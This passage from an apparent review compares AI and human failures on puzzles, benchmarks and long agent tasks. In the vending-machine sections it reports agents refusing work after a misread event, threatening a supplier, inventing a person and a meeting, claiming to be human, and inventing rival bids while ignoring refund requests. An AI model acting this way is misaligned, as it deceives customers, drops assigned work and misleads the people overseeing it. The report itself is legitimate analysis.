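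This is good evidence that GPT-4 could work out the analogies, but weaker evidence that counting was the obstacle. GPT-4 was told to give only the answer when it had no code, but with code it also wrote out its reasoning, which could have helped by itself. The results on one type of puzzle with two-place moves do support the counting explanation, because GPT-4 got nine out of ten wrong and had not used code to measure the gap between the letters in any of those nine.

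The counting explanation is least convincing for puzzles in which letters move only one place. In separate checks, Lewis and Mitchell asked models which letter came after a given one in the new alphabet, and they were usually right. So the models often failed the puzzles even though they could do the step that seems to require counting. The conditions still favored people, though, because they had time to look back and forth between the puzzle and the alphabet, while the models had to answer at once.

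Lewis and Mitchell's larger study also included a task with no alphabet. The solver fills in the missing cell of a three-by-three grid of digits, normally the one in the bottom right corner. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the usual grids, grids with the missing cell in a random position, and grids with symbols instead of digits.

| | Usual grid | Random position | Symbols |
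|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

The models beat people on the usual grids, where the missing cell is in the corner, but fell far behind when the cell was elsewhere. GPT-4 could locate the missing cell in all nine positions of a test grid, so it had not misread the format. When the missing cell is in the corner, the answer is also the natural continuation of the text, which is what language models learn to produce. This would explain why the models did so much better on the usual grids, whereas their ability to count would not.

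Both sides were partly right. GPT-4 could solve unfamiliar analogies with enough help, but its success depended on the format in ways that people's did not. None of these experiments included a reasoning model, so the dispute is about systems that have long since been replaced.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that could be made harder step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of discs grew. Near that point, they also began to write less reasoning, even though the puzzles were getting harder. Giving them the solution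 procedure barely helped.

Critics replied that the models had run out of room. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, because the solver has to move the upper *n* − 1 discs out of the way, move the largest disc and then put the others back on top:

moves(*n*) = 2 × moves(*n* − 1) + 1

The table assumes that each move takes about ten tokens to write. The last two columns show the chance of a perfect list for a solver who gets each move right 99% or 99.9% of the time, with independent errors.

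| Discs | Moves | Tokens | 99% per move | 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | under 0.01% | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Apple allowed up to 64,000 tokens of output, which was too few for a 15-disc list but easily enough for eight or ten discs, where the models were already failing. The output limit therefore explains only the failures on the largest puzzles. The last two columns show that a small, constant error rate is enough to produce a sudden collapse. Some models also wrote that they would stop because the list was getting too long. They failed to do what the user asked, but this doesn't show that they could not have continued.

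The best-known reply to Apple's paper was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Alex Lawsen, who wrote it with Claude and later described it as a joke that contained errors. It reported that models could write a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. This shows that they knew the procedure, although they may have memorized the program, which is a textbook exercise. Apple's test had combined two different abilities, knowing the procedure and carrying it out a thousand times without a slip.

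Lawsen's other objection, that some puzzles were impossible, is decisive for part of the data. In one of Apple's puzzles, pairs of people cross a river, and nobody may be with another person's partner unless their own partner is there. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Apple included such cases and counted the models' answers as failures. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a case that can be solved in 11 crossings.

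*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated both experiments. When the researchers used only river crossings that have a solution, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still ran into trouble at about eight discs, even when the researchers asked for the solution in small stages so that its length was no longer a problem. These results support Apple's conclusion about the Tower of Hanoi, but they also support its critics' objection to the river-crossing test.

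"The Illusion of Thinking", Apple's study of how models solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, tested no people. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who welcomed the study as evidence against language models, acknowledged that many people also fail with eight discs. Ten discs require 1,023 moves, which would take a person 85 minutes at five seconds a move. A person with a real puzzle can also see where the discs are, whereas a model has to reconstruct their positions from the moves it has written. A comparable test for people would be to write out all the moves on paper without any discs, and very few adults would finish without a mistake. The models' collapse on long puzzles therefore does not count as a non-human failure.

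Like language models, people do better or worse on this puzzle depending on how it is presented. In 1985, the psychologists Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon found that some retellings of a three-disc Tower of Hanoi took people 16 times as long to solve as others, although the underlying problem was the same.

Apple's most interesting finding is that giving the models a written procedure barely helped. A patient adult should get much further with the same instructions and a pencil than without them. If an experiment confirmed this, it would reveal a difference between people and those models that the raw scores do not.

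### Correct answers from unintended rules

Comparing scores can also make models look more like people than they are. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) checked how models reach correct answers on ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI but easier. Each puzzle is about a simple idea, such as inside and outside. The researchers asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for the finished grid and the rule behind it. People had given both in an earlier study.

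When the models received the grids as numbers, o3 scored 77.1% and people scored 73%. But the models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their color, and removing the first two. This rule fit the examples, but it relied on arbitrary color codes and gave the wrong grid for the test. In another puzzle, the answer was the color in the middle. Claude looked for the least frequent values and chose the second smallest, which happened to be correct.

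This criticism holds even though Claude's rule worked, because such a rule will fail as soon as the color codes change, whereas a person's rule will not. But the comparison was uneven, since people saw colored pictures, in which no color is larger than another, and could not have used Gemini's rule. A fairer test would give people the grids as numbers too, or change the numbers from one example to the next so that the shortcut stops working. Beger and colleagues also had to judge which rules counted as intended, and they had human rules only for puzzles that people had solved.

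When the tasks were presented as pictures instead of numbers, o3's accuracy with the same amount of reasoning fell to 5.6%, or 29.2% when it could run code. Yet a substantial share of the rules the models gave were the intended ones. The models often understood what to do but failed to produce the correct grid, partly because they misjudged its size. Accuracy alone would therefore have underrated the models on pictures, although it would have overrated them on numbers.

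A rule that fits a puzzle's examples only by coincidence should fail on further examples. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, instead of the usual three or so. Of the open-weight models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B did best, getting 63.5% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

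If a model with 63.5% accuracy made errors at random, it would get all ten cases right on about 1% of puzzles (0.635¹⁰). If it either applied the right rule perfectly or missed every case, it would get all ten right on 63.5% of puzzles. The real figure lies in between, so the models often solve some cases of a rule and miss others. They could be using a slightly wrong rule or applying the right one inconsistently.

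The models did worst on counting, ordering, and judging whether things are the same or different. Qwen scored 83% on puzzles about the center of a grid but 36% on those about same and different, the relation that Firestone's image classifiers had also failed on. The puzzles are new and have no published human scores, so it is too early to say that humans don't share this weakness. Mondorf and colleagues also looked inside the models and found that the models group puzzles by the operation required, such as recoloring or moving an object. The models therefore form some general concepts, though not always the ones the puzzles are about.

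### Measuring whether two solvers make the same mistakes

Two solvers with the same score may fail on entirely different questions. Error consistency measures how far their failures coincide beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two solvers agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the expected agreement is 0.68. If they actually agree on 74%, then

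κ = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.06 / 0.32 ≈ 0.19

A value of 1 would mean that the two solvers fail on exactly the same questions, and 0 that their errors overlap no more than expected by chance. The value here is 0.19. The solvers disagree on 26% of questions, so each is wrong alone on 13%, and both are wrong on another 7%. About a third of each solver's errors are therefore shared, compared with a fifth if the errors were unrelated.

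Researchers developed this use of κ for image classifiers. *LAION-C* (2025), a test that uses distorted pictures, found values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models, so they still made largely different mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) adapted the measure for language models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. The ordinary κ counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they are different, while their version also considers which answers the models gave and with what probability. They compared models with one another, not with people, and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In studies that use one model to check another's errors, the checker may therefore miss mistakes it would make itself.

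Error consistency is least useful for the failures that matter most here, those on questions people find easy. If people get 99% of the questions right and a model 90%, they would be expected to agree on 89.2% by chance. Even if the model missed every question that people missed, the two would agree on only 91%, and κ would be 0.17. A low value is unavoidable in this case because people make too few errors for the model to share. Researchers can learn more by collecting the few human errors, perhaps by putting people under time pressure, and comparing those answers with the model's.

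## Models at work over long tasks

An agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly and that can act through tools such as email. It may work for days, and each step depends on what it did and recorded earlier. Researchers have watched agents run small businesses to see which errors appear under these conditions. The individual steps are easy, but the researchers have much less control than in the experiments on single questions.

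### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), founders of the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, had nine models run a simulated vending machine. Each model starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds wholesalers online, orders by email, sets prices and instructs a second program to do the physical work, such as moving stock into the machine. At each step it sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can write notes and look them up. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the model cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row.

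The score is the agent's cash plus the value of its unsold stock. The table shows some of the results from five runs per model. The last column shows how far into a run the agent made its last sale, on average.

| | Average score | Worst run | Share of run until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
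| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 16% |

The human baseline is one person who had not seen the task before and worked through the same chat interface for five hours. That person reached day 67 and was still selling. If they had kept making about $5 a day, they would have passed o3-mini's average by about day 80. Backlund and Petersson expect people's results to vary much less than the models', because the participant thought bankruptcy was very unlikely however often they repeated the task. A single run is not enough to confirm this.

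In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked the stock and average daily sales of each product and noticed that sales rose at weekends, which the human participant missed. In its worst run, it sold nothing. The model could therefore run the business but did not do so every time.

### A delivery that had not arrived

Most of the failed runs began with the same small misunderstanding. After each order, the agent received an email with the expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had arrived and gave the instruction to restock. The restocking failed because the goods could arrive later in the day, and waiting a few hours would have solved the problem.

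The models then acted in very different ways. Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the business had failed, announced its closure and then found that the $2 fee was still leaving its account. It reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to continue, although it had $476 left. For about 1,300 messages, o3-mini wrote out the names of its tools instead of using them. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. The models rarely recovered, but in one run Gemini 2.0 Flash resumed selling after hundreds of idle messages, when it noticed the date on an old email.

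Backlund and Petersson tested whether the failures began when the agent's memory filled up. Across the nine models, the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.167, and they conclude that memory limits were not the cause. But the correlation rises to about 0.81 when Gemini 2.0 Pro, an outlier, is excluded. Even a high correlation would not prove that full memory caused the failures, because a model that uses few messages per day reaches both points later. The individual cases are better evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before.

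### A shop in Anthropic's office

Simulated customers follow a formula, so Andon Labs and Anthropic next tested a model with real customers. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

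The shop lost money. Claudius turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and it sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius announced that it would end the discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. After a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When they objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send several emails to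 Anthropic's security staff.

Claudius then wrote in its notes that it had met the security staff and been told that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person. No such meeting took place. After giving this explanation to employees, it stopped claiming to be human. Anthropic does not know what started or ended the episode. Parts of the setup were misleading, since Claudius had been told it was using email when it was using Slack, but nobody tested whether this contributed to the episode.

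### Later shops and newer models

In the second phase, the shop mostly made a profit. Anthropic's follow-up report on *Project Vend* (2025) credits much of the improvement to better research tools and to a rule that Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. But Anthropic had also replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, rewritten its instructions, and added records of customers and costs. Customers also grew tired of haggling. The report covers one business, with no parallel shop run under the old conditions, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. Running the old model with the new tools, and the new model with the old tools, would have helped to separate their effects.

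After a second agent was added as chief executive, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects that the business made money in spite of this manager, which used the same underlying model as Claudius. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night, ending in declarations of "eternal transcendence".

Claudius also remained easy to deceive. An employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive, and Claudius eventually announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected to the job. In December 2025, Wall Street Journal journalists tested a similar kiosk. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the kiosk bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish and ran out of money. The journalists were trying to get goods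 for free, so the result measures resistance to manipulation more than ordinary competence.

Simulated results have improved a great deal. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* covers a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In a September 2026 version of its leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.6 with $8,018. All started with $500. The best models kept using their tools at a steady rate, with no sign of the decline that had ended most of the earlier runs. At least in this simulation, the leading models no longer typically lose track of their work within weeks.

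Epoch AI's page on *Vending-Bench 2* compares these scores with Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times Astra's result. This is an estimate of what is possible, not a human baseline, because nobody has measured a person over the simulated year. The balance also doesn't show how the agent earned the money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented rival bids from suppliers, broke truces with competitors and ignored requests for refunds, which are serious faults that dishonest human traders also show.

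Models have done less well at running real shops. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco run by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with two human employees. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) gives monthly costs of roughly $14,300 and revenue of $6,000 to $8,000. The store was still losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The rent alone is $7,500 a month, so an experienced manager might have lost money there as well. The agent in charge of the company's café in Stockholm made a more revealing mistake. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff pointed out that the eggs would explode.

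### Earlier values that crowd out the latest one

One candidate cause of errors over long tasks is proactive interference, in which earlier information disrupts the recall of later updates. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of entries that repeatedly assigned new values to the same labels, then asked for the latest value of each. Similarly, a shop's records might change the price of a drink from $2.00 to $2.50 and then to $2.25. The latest values came shortly before the question, so the models did not have to search far back.

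Accuracy fell towards zero roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of updates, *n*:

accuracy ≈ *a* − *b* log *n*

Accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of updates doubled. The wrong answers were typically values that a later entry had replaced, and telling the models to ignore the earlier entries helped little.

Song and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the effect is larger in models than in people, but that comparison depends on the conditions. People who hear a long list of updates mix them up too. A model, however, has the whole text available, like a person with the list on the desk, and nearly every adult in that position would find the last entry. Under those conditions the error counts as a non-human failure, at least for the models of 2025.

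It is less clear whether interference also causes failures at work. It could explain why Claudius went back to offering discounts, since its history contained many discounts and only one decision to stop. Researchers could test this by removing the old discounts from the history and checking whether the decision lasted. In Vending-Bench, GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see 60,000 tokens of history than when it could see 10,000. Interference would produce this result, but so would any other difficulty with long texts. Interference doesn't explain the misread delivery dates, because the agents drew a false conclusion from the latest email instead of recalling an old one.

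### Notes in place of learning

The other candidate cause is the lack of continual learning, meaning lasting changes in a system as a result of its experience. A model's parameters normally stay the same after release, so an agent that makes a mistake on Monday can avoid repeating it on Tuesday only if a record of the mistake is still in the visible history or the agent looks it up in its notes. A new employee also takes notes, but after a month in the job they remember much of what they have learned without looking at the notes.

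Notes are a poor substitute if the agent doesn't use them well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day in Vending-Bench and never read any of them. Agents with a shorter visible history needed notes more, but Backlund and Petersson found no significant difference in how often agents used them. The human participant wrote down only what they would need again, such as suppliers' addresses and account numbers. Notes can also preserve an error, as Claudius's record of the imaginary security meeting could have done.

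The ARC-AGI-3 games test part of this explanation under more controlled conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on them when the software preserved its earlier reasoning than when it had to rely on notes. But keeping information during a game is different from learning from it permanently. *AutoVend* (2026), another vending-machine simulation, mentions newer tests of whether agents turn experience into reusable skills. The improvement in the second phase of Project Vend did not require such learning. People had studied the first phase's mistakes and written procedures to prevent them, so the staff did most of the lasting learning.

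### Consistent and erratic errors

A model that always makes the same mistake needs a different remedy from one that makes a new mistake on each run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by running models repeatedly on the same task and splitting the error into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which changes from run to run. For numerical answers, the split is

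average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a vending machine will sell ten drinks tomorrow, and a model predicts seven in half its runs and nine in the other half. Its average prediction is eight, so its bias is −2, which squares to 4. Each prediction is one drink away from the average, so the variance is 1. The total error is the sum of the two, 5, and a fifth of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call this share error-incoherence. If the model instead predicted six in half its runs and 14 in the other half, it would have no bias, and all its error would come from variance.

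Across all the tasks and leading models the researchers measured, the erratic share of the error grew as a model spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size differed between experiments, so the researchers doubt that larger models alone will solve the problem. The result concerns the share of the error, not its amount, so a model that stopped making consistent mistakes would become more "incoherent" while improving. Models also tend to work longer on harder tasks, so the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of difficulty.

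In the failed vending runs, models from different companies consistently made the same mistake about deliveries, but their reactions to it were erratic. A line in the instructions might prevent the mistake. On short questions, by contrast, Astra's few errors recurred in the same families.

### Task lengths at two levels of success

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. On METR's original set of tasks, mostly in software, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes. For an 80% success rate, the estimate was 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long.

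METR fits a curve in which the success rate falls with the logarithm of task length. The two figures determine this curve, and it implies that the model would still fail about 9% of tasks that take a person five minutes. If failures came from a constant risk of error per minute, the 80% length would be about 93 minutes. The reported 80% length is much lower, which suggests that some short tasks are hard for the model for reasons other than their length.

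Reliability is only part of the gap, however. A 50% success rate can mean that the model solves every task half the time, or that it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. The estimates also date from 2025. By May 2026, the best models had reached about 16 hours at the 50% level. METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond that length.

### Errors an employee might also make

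Many of Claudius's mistakes would be unremarkable in a new shop assistant. Inexperienced people give discounts to friendly customers, set prices before checking the costs and assume that a parcel due today has arrived. In the second phase, Claudius and its chief executive agreed to sell onions in January at a price fixed in advance. An obscure American law of 1958 bans such contracts, and most experienced managers would make the same error. The agents cancelled the plan when an employee told them about the law.

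The strongest candidates for non-human failures in this evidence are reporting a $2 fee to the FBI and then refusing to work for hundreds of messages, and promising to deliver goods in person without having a body. Tiredness does not explain either one, though it might explain a forgotten order or a decision reversed a few days later. Both failures come from models released in 2024 and early 2025. Ordering eggs for a café with no stove is a less certain example. Anyone standing in the kitchen would notice the missing stove, but a person managing the café only by email might not.

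No one has tested how well people run the simulated business over a long period under the agents' conditions. The only human run lasted five hours, too short for fatigue or boredom to have much effect. A better baseline would have several people use the same text interface for the full 2,000 messages, with no colleague to ask for help.

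## Theory and small training experiments on why the failures arise

Some failures have a specific cause, such as tokens that hide a word's letters or a training objective that favors likely text. Researchers have also proposed broader explanations. A model may do too little computation for each token, accumulate small errors, or learn many narrow rules where a person learns one general rule. Its developers may train it unevenly, or it may lack experience of the world it has read about. Several could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about whether larger models, longer reasoning or extra training will remove the failures.

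Much of the evidence comes from mathematical proofs and from small networks trained on a single task. Researchers know exactly what data these networks were trained on, which outsiders don't know about commercial models. But a small network may not behave like a large one trained on much of the internet.

### Too little computation for each token

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once and passes its output to the next. A network with 48 layers therefore does 48 rounds of computation before it produces a token, however hard the question is.

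A transformer that has to answer immediately is at a disadvantage on tasks that need many steps in sequence. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and a text lists a thousand swaps. A person reading the list updates the ball's position after each swap. The transformer has too few layers to process the swaps one at a time. It can combine some of them in parallel, but only up to a limit. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) reviews proofs that a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve every such problem for lists of every length, even with ideal parameters. The proofs rest on standard but unproven assumptions in computer science.

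A model can get around the limit by writing out its steps. If it writes down the ball's position after each swap, that position becomes part of the text, and the next step needs only one update. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a given number of written steps adds to what a model can compute for a question *n* tokens long.

| Written steps | For 1,000 tokens, roughly | What a transformer can solve |
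|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Not the cup problem, if the list is long enough |
| log *n* | 10 | Little more than with no steps |
| *n* | 1,000 | The cup problem, and any other task that takes one reading and a fixed amount of memory |
| *n*² | 1,000,000 | Whether a network of one-way streets connects two places |
| Any fixed power of *n* | varies | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a time that is a fixed power of *n* |

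The theory agrees with results from larger models, which were better at counting letters when they first spelled out the word, and at forming unusual acronyms when they reasoned before answering.

However, the proofs concern lists of unlimited length, so they can't be used to predict how many swaps a particular model can handle. For a model that writes out its steps, they show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. Limited computation is a good explanation of why models need to write out long calculations, but a poor one for the many non-human failures on very short tasks. The car wash question, in which models forget about the car, takes perhaps two steps, and DeepSeek R1 still missed many questions of that type after reasoning about them.

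### Errors that add up

A small, constant error rate can ruin a long task, as the Tower of Hanoi calculation showed. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will complete 100 steps without a mistake in only about 37% of attempts:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If *p* is the accuracy per step, the number of steps *n* at which the chance of success falls to one half is

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

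This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. Two models with these accuracies would look almost the same on short tasks, but the more accurate one could handle tasks ten times as long.

According to Merrill and Sabharwal, *Faith and Fate*, a 2023 study by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, found that GPT-4 did worse on problems with deeper computation graphs, meaning longer chains of intermediate results that depend on one another. Accumulating errors would produce this pattern, because a longer chain has more steps that can go wrong. Limited computation per token would also produce it, so the correlation does not favor either explanation.

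The calculation above assumes that a model never corrects a mistake. If it corrected nine out of ten, its error rate would fall from 1% to 0.1% per step, and it would complete 100 steps in about 90% of attempts.

Training with noise can help a network cope with its own errors. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained small transformers to predict the path of a planet. Each network received 50 positions and predicted the next 50, using its own predictions as input. Small early errors grew quickly, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off into space. Liu and colleagues then added random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network had to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs. With a moderate amount of noise, it followed the true orbit closely.

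Results from large models are also evidence against a constant, independent error rate. Claude Opus 4.5's task length at 80% success was much shorter than such a rate would imply, and GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on easy questions recurred in a few families rather than at random. People accumulate errors too, but models differ from people when they continue for hundreds of steps after a mistake that a person would have noticed, as some of the vending-machine agents did.

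### A network that fails the easiest puzzle

Bhatia trained a network that almost always solves the 15 puzzle, which takes many moves, although both explanations so far predict that tasks with more steps will be harder. He generated a million random starting boards, had a conventional program solve them, and trained the network to imitate the solutions. On 3,000 new boards, the network made the same moves as the program in 2,996 cases, solved two more by a different route, and failed on the other two. It could not have memorized these solutions, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards.

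Bhatia then gave the network a board that was one move from being solved. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. He also gave it a solved board, where it should have ended the game at once, but it again made several moves and lost. The network gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

The network did almost perfectly on the kinds of board it was trained on but badly on boards that a six-year-old could solve. The cause is the training data. Most random boards take at least 30 moves to solve, and only about one in three million can be solved in 20 or fewer, so a million random boards would most likely include none that easy.

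The network had seen the solved board a million times, though, at the end of every solution. In nearly all of the test games, it reached that board and correctly wrote the full stop that ends the game. It failed only when the game started with that board. A person who understands the puzzle chooses a move based only on where the tiles are, but the network's choice also depended on the earlier moves.

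This is the best small-scale example of a non-human failure because the task is trivial for people and the cause is known. The network's moves alone don't show whether it lacks a general method or has one but misreads unusual starting boards. Researchers had to look inside a different network to distinguish these possibilities.

### A map of Manhattan

A world model is an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged or works that a system can use for many tasks. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers form one from taxi routes. Each training example gave a starting point and a destination in Manhattan, followed by a list of directions such as north or southwest. One transformer learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third from random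 routes.

All three networks almost always proposed a legal turn. Vafa and colleagues show why this proves little using a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

Vafa and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. If two routes end at the same corner and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same ones. The network trained on wandering scored 0.50 on this test, where 1 is perfect, and the others scored 0.10 or less. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the wandering network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets.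 As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional random errors could not explain the impossible streets.

They concluded that the networks were far from recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, challenged this for the network trained on wandering, showing that it had an accurate map and used it. They found a distinct pattern of internal activity for almost every intersection. When they replaced one intersection's pattern with another's, the network usually took the correct turn for the new location.

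The network sometimes misidentified its current intersection. The patterns for different intersections overlap, so it can confuse them when the signal for its position is weak. These errors happened mostly on long trips. The trips used to draw the map covered a median distance of 32 moves, compared with 9 in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

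Most of these slips did no harm. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns, so when the network mistook one intersection for another, the turn it chose was often still legal. The network also used its recent positions to work out where it was again, a form of self-correction that nobody had designed.

The table compares the three networks. The last row is the share of intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could identify from the network's activity at least 90% of the time.

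| | Shortest routes | Varying traffic | Wandering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced at random | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Same continuations from the same place (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Intersections identified inside the network | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |

The original conclusion holds for the two networks trained on efficient routes but is too strong for the third, which trained on wandering routes. All three learned by predicting the next turn, so that objective does not by itself prevent a network from forming a good map. The routes' coverage seems to have mattered more. The amount of data may also have contributed, since the third network trained on almost three times as many tokens as the one for varying traffic and about 40 times as many as the one for shortest routes.

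People use such shortcuts too. A commuter who has memorized one route may get lost after a single road closure, but they can usually tell that they are lost and will look for a street sign or ask someone.

### Orbits without gravitation

A second experiment asked whether a network that predicts planets' positions also learns the law that moves them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. By Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

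*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

The transformer's answers fitted a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not include distance. As a check, Vafa and colleagues gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, and the formula fitted to its answers was Newton's law every time. They conclude that the transformer relied on separate rules for separate cases.

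Liu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the input format. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, with no initial information that neighboring tokens stood for neighboring places. The map of space it learned was too imprecise to calculate distances well. When they used ordinary numbers instead and gave a network 100 earlier positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly. With only two positions, it encoded the gravitational force instead. Their simulation was simpler than the original, with one planet and one time interval, but it shows that a transformer can form a compact rule and that the design of the task affects which rule it forms.

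The network with the ellipses was also more accurate at long predictions. Its method resembles Johannes Kepler's, who described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. Nearly every adult would fail to discover gravitation from a list of coordinates, so humans share this failure. The orbit experiments are evidence that accurate prediction does not require the rule a physicist would use.

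### Whether large models do the same

Some evidence suggests that large models use piecemeal rules. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about who sits where in a row of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, its judgments about which further statements were possible often differed between the two sets, and it scored only 0.21 on the test of consistent continuations.

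The ARC Prize Foundation found something similar when it examined 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at the ARC-AGI-3 games. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the models noticed what individual actions did but could not combine these observations into an understanding of the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth step that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game *Breakout*.

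GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on these games a few months later, so this weakness was not a permanent limit of large models. The GPT-4 results, which are even older, make it plausible that large models have used piecemeal rules, but models trained on more varied material may use broader rules.

### Training where answers can be checked

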